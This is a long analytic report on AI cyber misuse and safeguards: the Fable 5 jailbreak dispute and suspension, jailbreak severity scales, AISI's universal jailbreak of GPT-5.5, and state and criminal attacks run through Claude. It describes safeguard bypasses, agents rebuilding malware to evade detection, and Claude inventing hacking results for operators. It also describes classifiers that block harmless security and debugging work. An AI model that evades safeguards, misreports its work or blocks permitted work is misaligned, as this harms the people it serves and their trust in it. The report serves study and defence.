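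Restricted release gives defenders a head start only until somebody else offers a similar model. AISI published its first results for GPT-5.5 about three weeks after Glasswing launched, and they were close to Mythos Preview's. Axios concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. The Decoder noted that GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The adaptation buffer for this level of ability may have lasted only weeks.

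### Finding flaws and repairing them

Even a long head start would be of limited use if defenders could not fix the flaws they found. In March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, three prominent security experts said in an interview that AI was already finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Anthropic soon reported the same problem. By 22 May, it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and it wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

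Much of that work falls to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. By Anthropic's count in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, or 14%. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A patch also protects only the users who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was.

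In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. He also disputes the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has since published a ledger of flaws in open-source software, and the security company VulnCheck counted its entries in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 37,966 entries, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

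Some findings are not worth a maintainer's time. In the ledger, 1,654 were marked as duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. According to VulnCheck, maintainers have to settle questions for each report such as whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and whether somebody had already found the flaw. This is slow, and a model that produces more reports gives them more of this work.

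But the ledger covers only part of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that outsiders can count only the open-source findings, while companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix their own software without appearing in the figures. The total is certainly much larger than the ledger shows. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the number of flaws verified through Glasswing at 129,000 or more.

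This is a good reason not to treat 217 as the total number of repairs. It does not explain why the ledger gained so few new fixes while thousands of findings arrived, since both counts cover open-source software. Slow record-keeping could explain some of the gap, but the maintainers' requests for fewer reports suggest that much of it is real. Large companies can assign more engineers to repairs or use AI to write and test patches, while a volunteer project may have only a few people who know the code well enough to approve a change.

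## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Two months later the company released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, to everyone, with stronger safeguards. After researchers found a way past those safeguards, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model within three days of its release. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the finding was, and they had no shared standard for judging it.

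### Launch, suspension and return

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that blocked risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and, in most cases, passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 when it did largely because it was more confident in its safeguards.

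Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic expected somebody to succeed eventually, so it tried to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

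Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, then found a way to bypass the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, describes reports that Amazon shared its findings with the Trump administration and that the White House became concerned about China's access to the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's report that the government asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

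At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the Commerce Department had used its national security export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish who their users are.

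On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

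### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and unlocked only one borderline behaviour. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin" and said Amazon's finding fell within it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists, among them the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

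This is good evidence that Amazon's results would have given an attacker little that was new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. If the researchers tried only easy targets, other models would match their results even if the technique could also have unlocked help with harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, but its post gives no results for harder targets and no success rates for the models it compared.

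The exploit code also complicates Anthropic's account. Anthropic's 12 June statement mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its 30 June post was the first to mention the code, but still described the finding as routine defensive work. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the activities Fable 5 should block. Both descriptions could be accurate if the exploit was trivial, as Haiku 4.5's success suggests.

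The government cited national security. Bove reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them maliciously. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details, and by that evening officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Bove and RANE do not say whether officials had evidence beyond Amazon's findings, or whether anyone in government had tried the technique on a harder target.

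Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. If Anthropic has summarised CAISI's view correctly, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the suspension. But they may have reached that view only after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a gap that worries national security officials.

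There is a reasonable case for suspending a model before the facts are clear, because a government can lift a suspension but cannot undo a cyberattack. Anthropic objected mainly to the standard this would set. Every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so treating one as grounds for a recall would, it argued, stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

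Within days of Fable 5's launch, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safety controls. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that the company disputed calling this a jailbreak, saying the demonstration had not bypassed its classifiers.

### What changed before the model returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. Better evidence came in late July, when the low-cost attacks described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* produced no universal jailbreak for the restored model.

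The repair also made the model less useful. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 then notifies the user that the request was blocked and sends it to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had complained that the model was too restrictive even before the suspension. If Anthropic was right about the severity of the bypass, more of programmers' harmless requests are now being blocked to prevent something that was never very dangerous.

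Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help run tests. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It also promised computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on how people misuse its models. These commitments may matter more than the classifier, because they make officials more likely to hear about the next bypass from the developer, along with evidence about its severity.

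Anthropic opened a channel for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to monitor such channels day and night. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds the programme more open than usual. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can tell other affected companies about the same jailbreak. But the programme does not pay for reports or cover biological or chemical misuse. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

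Another safeguard, in use since June, prompts Fable 5 after it answers to judge whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared these judgements with those of a stronger classifier. Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

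Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most flags can be false alarms when misuse is rare. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, the system would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would depend heavily on the priority scores. The system also flags conversations too late to stop the first harmful answer, but Anthropic says it has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

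This kind of monitoring is easier if the developer keeps customers' data, but Anthropic admitted that the 30-day rule had harmed its relations with customers. In September it introduced a system for businesses that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

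Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Without one, developers do not know which findings to fix first, and governments do not know when to intervene. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and had published an early version by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale was modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

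The draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
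| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example when the developer has no quick fix or when the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

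Because capability gain depends on what else is available, the same jailbreak can receive different scores at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A CJS score, like any threat assessment, therefore needs a date. A score can also become too low if a technique that unlocked nothing special in one model still works on a more capable successor.

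On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic drafted the scale and would benefit from that rating. If officials thought the technique could unlock more than Amazon had demonstrated, they would score its capability gain differently. The scale can show exactly where the two sides disagree, but they would still need to test the technique on harder targets to settle the matter.

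Other scales weigh different things. The security programme 0DIN rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10, and 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula that amounts to:

score = 3 × subjects + 3 × danger + 2.5 × vendors + 1.5 × models

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first two measure how well the jailbreak works across subjects and how dangerous the outputs are, and the last two are the shares of tested vendors and models that it affects. A jailbreak that scores 1 on the first two terms but affects only one of five vendors and one of ten models gets 3 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.15, or about 6.7. A jailbreak that works only on the world's best hacking model therefore cannot reach the top of 0DIN's scale, although it could reach the top of Anthropic's.

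According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in November that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's four axes, which suggests some agreement about what matters. But the system was still a proposal five months after the suspension.

### The test of GPT-5.5

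In spring 2026 AISI had found what looks like a more serious jailbreak in a competing product, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It tested the model's cyber safeguards before release, at OpenAI's invitation, and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. OpenAI reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied for the test, including tasks that took the model many steps.

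OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final version because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other red-team exercises, but those results do not replace a second attempt by the team that had broken through the earlier safeguards.

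The jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would almost certainly score higher than Amazon's for breadth. It would probably score higher for capability gain too, since AISI thought that GPT-5.5 without safeguards might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own. It might score low for discoverability, because it took experts to find it and they reported it privately. The published evidence suggests that Amazon's finding was less severe but had more severe consequences.

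Timing explains part of the difference. AISI was working with OpenAI before the release, when there was no product to withdraw, so the natural response was to repair the safeguards. Amazon's finding concerned a model already on sale. It also reached officials who had the power to restrict access, and by Anthropic's account they acted before giving the company any written evidence.

The underlying models also differed in capability. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. An official who believed that description had reason to worry about any gap in those safeguards, even if the first demonstration was harmless. GPT-5.5 was about as capable as a model Anthropic had announced two months before Fable 5.

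Politics may also have played a part. An executive order of 2 June had just given the government a new approach to the security of advanced AI. Relations with Anthropic were already poor because the Department of Defense had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove describes the outcome as an uneasy truce. These events do not show that officials acted for political reasons, but that possibility is difficult to rule out without a published standard for intervening.

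The withdrawal had one advantage over the quieter repair of GPT-5.5. CAISI tested Fable 5's new safeguards before the model went back on sale, whereas GPT-5.5 went on sale with safeguards that AISI had been unable to check. Requiring the original testers to attack the repaired version before release would give the same assurance without a recall.

### What blocked requests cost defenders

Security staff object that safeguards like these hinder their work, which includes breaking into their own company's systems to find weaknesses and writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real. In July, Anthropic put penetration testing, bug bounties and exploit development in a category it calls "high-risk dual use". It acknowledged that security professionals do this work every day, but said that Fable 5 would block it until Anthropic could limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

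The next category down, "low-risk dual use", includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. Debugging and repairing known flaws are in the benign category, which the classifiers are supposed to leave alone, but debugging is one of the tasks that the post-suspension classifier interrupts more often. At launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, but this average over all users is a poor measure of how often the switch affects people who work on security all day.

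A council of outside advisers raised similar concerns with OpenAI about GPT-5.5. It recommended leaving many kinds of authorised vulnerability research open to everyone, as long as people worked on their own systems, open-source software or laboratory set-ups, and the model produced only defensive results, such as a test that a patch works. The council thought some advanced tasks might be too sensitive for the general public but important for verified defenders.

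Developers reply that such people can apply for wider access. OpenAI expanded its trusted-access scheme with GPT-5.5, and instead of banning users whose requests trigger its monitors, it may invite them to apply. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. On that view, a legitimate defender loses part of this period with every week spent without access.

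Verification is a reasonable solution for a large company with a security department, but it is less helpful to a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project, or a programmer who runs into the classifier while fixing an ordinary bug and has never thought of applying. The June suspension also showed that verified users can lose access. Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 for defence lost it along with everyone else, and the first organisations the government let back two weeks later were all American. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when Fable 5 returned.

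## What attackers have done with AI and how developers responded

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can learn how attackers use it from the requests they send, without having to rely on tests. Anthropic has published reports on misuse of its Claude models since March 2025. In autumn 2026, British and American agencies also began to describe AI-assisted attacks from the victims' side.

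### How a developer finds misuse

Many investigations start when a classifier blocks a request or staff notice an odd pattern of activity. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic saw about 70 supposedly independent news websites publish almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Others start with a tip. The research group All Eyes on Wagner alerted the company to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

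Investigators then look for linked accounts, since persistent attackers rarely depend on one. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Shared servers and similar behaviour can connect accounts that look separate, and Anthropic tries to trace them to one organisation so that it can ban them together. It also uses its findings to write new detection rules and shares them with the authorities and other companies. For example, a Chinese studio used Claude to write messages for fake dating profiles and other developers' models to produce pictures and suggest replies. Anthropic passed its findings to those developers, each of which could otherwise see only its own part of the fraud.

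A ban may not keep a user out for long. In May 2026 a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks that had hidden the users' location. The operator was back within days, and then changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, concludes that one company's safety rules have limited effect. The research continued despite the block, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

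Bans are also less useful when attackers use someone else's account. Attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so their activity appears under the customer's name. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks. Another, a lone activist, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

### One criminal and 17 organisations

Anthropic's first report, in March 2025, described a commercial network that sold influence campaigns. In August the company reported on a criminal who had used AI to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

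The criminal used Claude Code, a programming tool that can also run commands, to search for vulnerable systems, collect passwords and copy data. The tool then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, but occasionally higher.

The criminal gave Claude preferred methods and a false reason for the work, but left many decisions to it, including which data to steal. Anthropic described these decisions as tactical and strategic. Three months later, it wrote that people had still been "very much in the loop" in such operations. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can direct an operation and leave most choices to the model, but they make it hard to say exactly how much autonomy increased between the reports.

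Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed this operation. It banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and added a second detection method. It also gave partners technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that help others recognise the same attacker.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

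The group built a system in which Claude divided an attack into tasks and assigned them to other copies of itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

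Anthropic roughly estimated Claude's share of the work from the speed, number and pattern of requests. That share is different from responsibility for the result, because choosing a target takes a few minutes but determines who gets hurt. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

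The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping a system for detecting autonomous attacks early.

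Because the group had relied mainly on freely available security tools, Anthropic predicted that other attackers would copy the approach. In September 2026 the company reported that attackers of every kind it had investigated, from state services to individuals, were working this way. Some had built their own software for coordinating AI agents, and others had downloaded existing software.

### Malware that AI agents rebuild

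The September 2026 report also describes GTG-20006, a group with at least one Russian-speaking operator. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it has observed misusing AI. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and companies that make military drones or parts for them. To reach some of these targets, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

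AI helped at every stage. It researched targets, set up and sent deceptive emails, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People made each targeting decision and stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

The group's agents also monitored whether security products had started to detect its malware. If one had, the agents altered the malware and tested it until the product no longer recognised it. Security companies used to impose a real cost on attackers each time they learned to recognise a tool, because somebody then had to rebuild it. If defenders take D days to recognise each new version and attackers take R days to replace it, the attackers have a working tool for this share of the time:

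D / (D + R)

As an invented example, suppose defenders take three days to detect a tool and attackers take two weeks to rebuild it. The attackers then have a working tool about 18% of the time. If AI agents can rebuild it in two hours, that rises to 97%, even though the defenders are no slower. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can now outpace traditional detection "at least in theory", and gives no figures for how quickly this group rebuilt its tools. Security products that look for suspicious behaviour as well as known files should be harder to evade in this way.

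Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered the group or which safeguards it changed in response. It says that in all the hacking cases in the report, it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support.

The number of targets stayed in the tens across the three cases (17, about 30, and more than 20). The work people had to do between choosing a target and receiving the stolen data changed more.

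### Speed, scale and depth

In these reports, uplift means the extra harm an attacker caused by using AI. Anthropic tries to judge how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It gives no scoring rules or exact definitions, so the middle column of this table is an interpretation based on its cases.

| Aspect | What it appears to mean | Example from the September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
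| Speed | How quickly an attacker gets from first access to the goal | An intruder with one stolen login token had full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours |
| Scale | How many victims an attacker can deal with at once | An intruder took login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work |
| Depth | How much an attacker can do with an unfamiliar system or with stolen material | GTG-20006 took several days to work out the design, parts and suppliers of a stolen drone vision system |

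Speed matters to the developer as well as the victim, because a ten-day investigation can stop a long espionage campaign but not a theft that is over in three hours.

These judgements have no control group, unlike the laboratory trials in biology. The activist who used stolen keys targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and got inside at least 14 of them. Anthropic believes such a campaign would previously have required a team. This is plausible, but talented individuals broke into many organisations before AI could help them, and nobody knows what this one would have managed without it.

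More autonomy also does not necessarily mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a person directed every step. Influence campaigns can produce a lot of content with little effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on its fake news sites, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. The Russian campaigns that reached more people did so through state broadcasters that already had an audience.

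In other cases, people used the model mainly for engineering work. Basu describes a weapons team in Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets, and a consultant in Mali who used it to help build a surveillance system for 25 million phones. Tests of a model's hacking or biology skills would not have measured either kind of help.

### Why the strongest models are missing from the cases

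Only one misuse case in the September 2026 report involves Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class. It is a case of illicit distillation, and appears to be an attempt by the Chinese developer Zhipu to copy Fable's hacking abilities. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is a normal technique, but Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission. OpenAI has warned about the practice since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026.

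Zhipu's attempt is the report's best evidence that stronger safeguards make a difference. After Fable's safeguards made the attempt less effective, Zhipu abandoned Fable for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Attackers want the newest models. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Lack of interest is therefore unlikely to explain why Fable and Mythos are missing from the other cases.

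But a simpler explanation for much of their absence is that few attackers could have used them. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were never on general sale, and Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of those nine months, because of its June launch and the suspension that followed. Some misuse from those weeks may also have come to light too late for the report, and any misuse that got past Fable's safeguards without Anthropic noticing would be missing too.

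The report offers stronger evidence that attackers switch models than that they stop. One researcher, working on versions of bird flu adapted to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic thinks the classifiers on its better models forced the researcher to use these, and that the help they gave was mostly clerical. If so, the safeguards considerably reduced the uplift, though the research continued.

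Hackers who moved to weaker models lost less. GTG-20006 and the attackers who broke into companies within hours all used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Fable or Mythos. A threat assessment of only a developer's newest model would miss these operations, because they used models that were already on sale and had weaker safeguards.

Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, and Anthropic's biology classifier mostly let them continue. The classifier is designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and it cannot detect what an expert intends to do with a new compound. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to people it has vetted.

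### The warnings of autumn 2026

Government agencies' warnings are a useful check on developers' reports because agencies hear about attacks from victims, while developers see them from the attacker's side.

On 3 November the head of the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet observed a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. On 24 November the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise must therefore have begun before the first warning. The two statements may concern different things, since the first was about software flaws in general and the second about attacks that used AI. The agency may also have needed several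 weeks of incident reports to recognise the trend.

The later statement, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which are agent frameworks for hacking that security teams originally used for authorised testing. The NCSC said attackers were combining these frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC identified a framework called ARTEX as the most prominent.

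The FBI had issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November that traced malicious use to at least August. On 5 December it extended the warning to the whole class of tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) says attackers have used such tools since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. (The Trump administration has directed agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had reported "numerous" incidents.

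ARTEX also shows that removing a tool can do little once people have copies. Its developers released it in July, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% (7,596) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers, and there might have been even more if the tool had stayed on GitHub, but the removal did not stop it from spreading.

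Security companies give more detail about individual campaigns. CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. Microsoft described another group, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state, whose agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems. In several attacks, this group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation, close to the times in Anthropic's cases. The Hacker News connects PentAGI, a framework that appears in several of Anthropic's cases, with Google's November finding that hackers were using AI agents.

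The agencies and Anthropic largely agree that AI has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", so organisations that install updates and protect their passwords should still stop many of these attacks. At least one of Anthropic's cases is an exception. The activist in the European campaign used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular system for building websites. The attack worked against at least four sites, and installing updates doesn't protect against a flaw like this until someone has fixed it.

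The warnings are good evidence that the attacks are real and widespread, but none of them includes the number of attacks, so they can't provide the number of attempts needed to calculate risk. CISA does not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. Some of the apparent increase may come from victims having learned what to look for.

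The technical details in a warning also go out of date. The FBI published internet addresses that attackers had used, but cautioned that harmless users might later receive the same ones. It told organisations to treat the list as a historical record and check it against other evidence before blocking any of the addresses.

### What developers cannot count

Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were the most notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse. Its study of 832 accounts gives a broader picture. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5%, or about 54 accounts, had used it to help move through a network after breaking in. Someone who read only the case studies could easily think that operations like GTG-20006 were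 much more common than they are.

Neither the cases nor the study can show how much misuse Anthropic failed to detect. If it finds 100 operations one year and 200 the next, misuse may have doubled, or its detection may have improved. Outside tips could provide a rough check. Suppose independent researchers discover 20 operations on a platform, and the developer had already found 15 of them. That would suggest the developer detects about three quarters of all operations, so if it had found 100 in total, the true number would be about 133. This method would overestimate the share detected if the same operations were easy for everyone to find, which is likely, but it would be better than no estimate. It would also require developers to publish how each investigation began, which Anthropic does for only some of its cases.

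Each developer also sees only what happens on its own platform. Anthropic can report what GTG-20006 did with Claude, but not what the group may have done with other models. Mishcon de Reya adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open models to avoid being watched. When an attacker runs a model on their own computer, no developer receives the requests, and there is no account to ban.

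## Open-weight models, whose safeguards cannot be updated

When somebody finds a jailbreak for a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer can retrain a classifier, ban the account or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, switch the model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) can't recall the copies people download, fix weaknesses in them, monitor their use or ban anyone from using them. It can publish a better-protected successor, but nobody has to switch to it.

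Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so this safeguard does reach every user. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, notes that people who have the weights can often reverse such training easily. One person can do this and share the altered copy with everyone else. In the earlier example, safeguards added 20 days to a 40-day project, and using an altered copy would remove almost all of that delay. Clymer and colleagues' simulated developer had about a month to respond to a universal jailbreak, but a developer that has published its weights cannot respond.

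An assessment of an open-weight model therefore has to stay valid for longer than the few months that a company selling access can rely on a test before repeating it. A company that publishes weights has to judge what people will be able to do with the model for as long as copies exist, including after they have trained it further and connected it to better agent software.

### The adaptation buffer

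Nobody can withdraw a published model, so defenders have to do much of their work before one with a given dangerous ability appears. The time they have before malicious users gain cheap access to that ability is called the adaptation buffer. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, introduced the term in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that governments cannot permanently stop a capability from spreading, and should use the time before it spreads to make society harder to harm.

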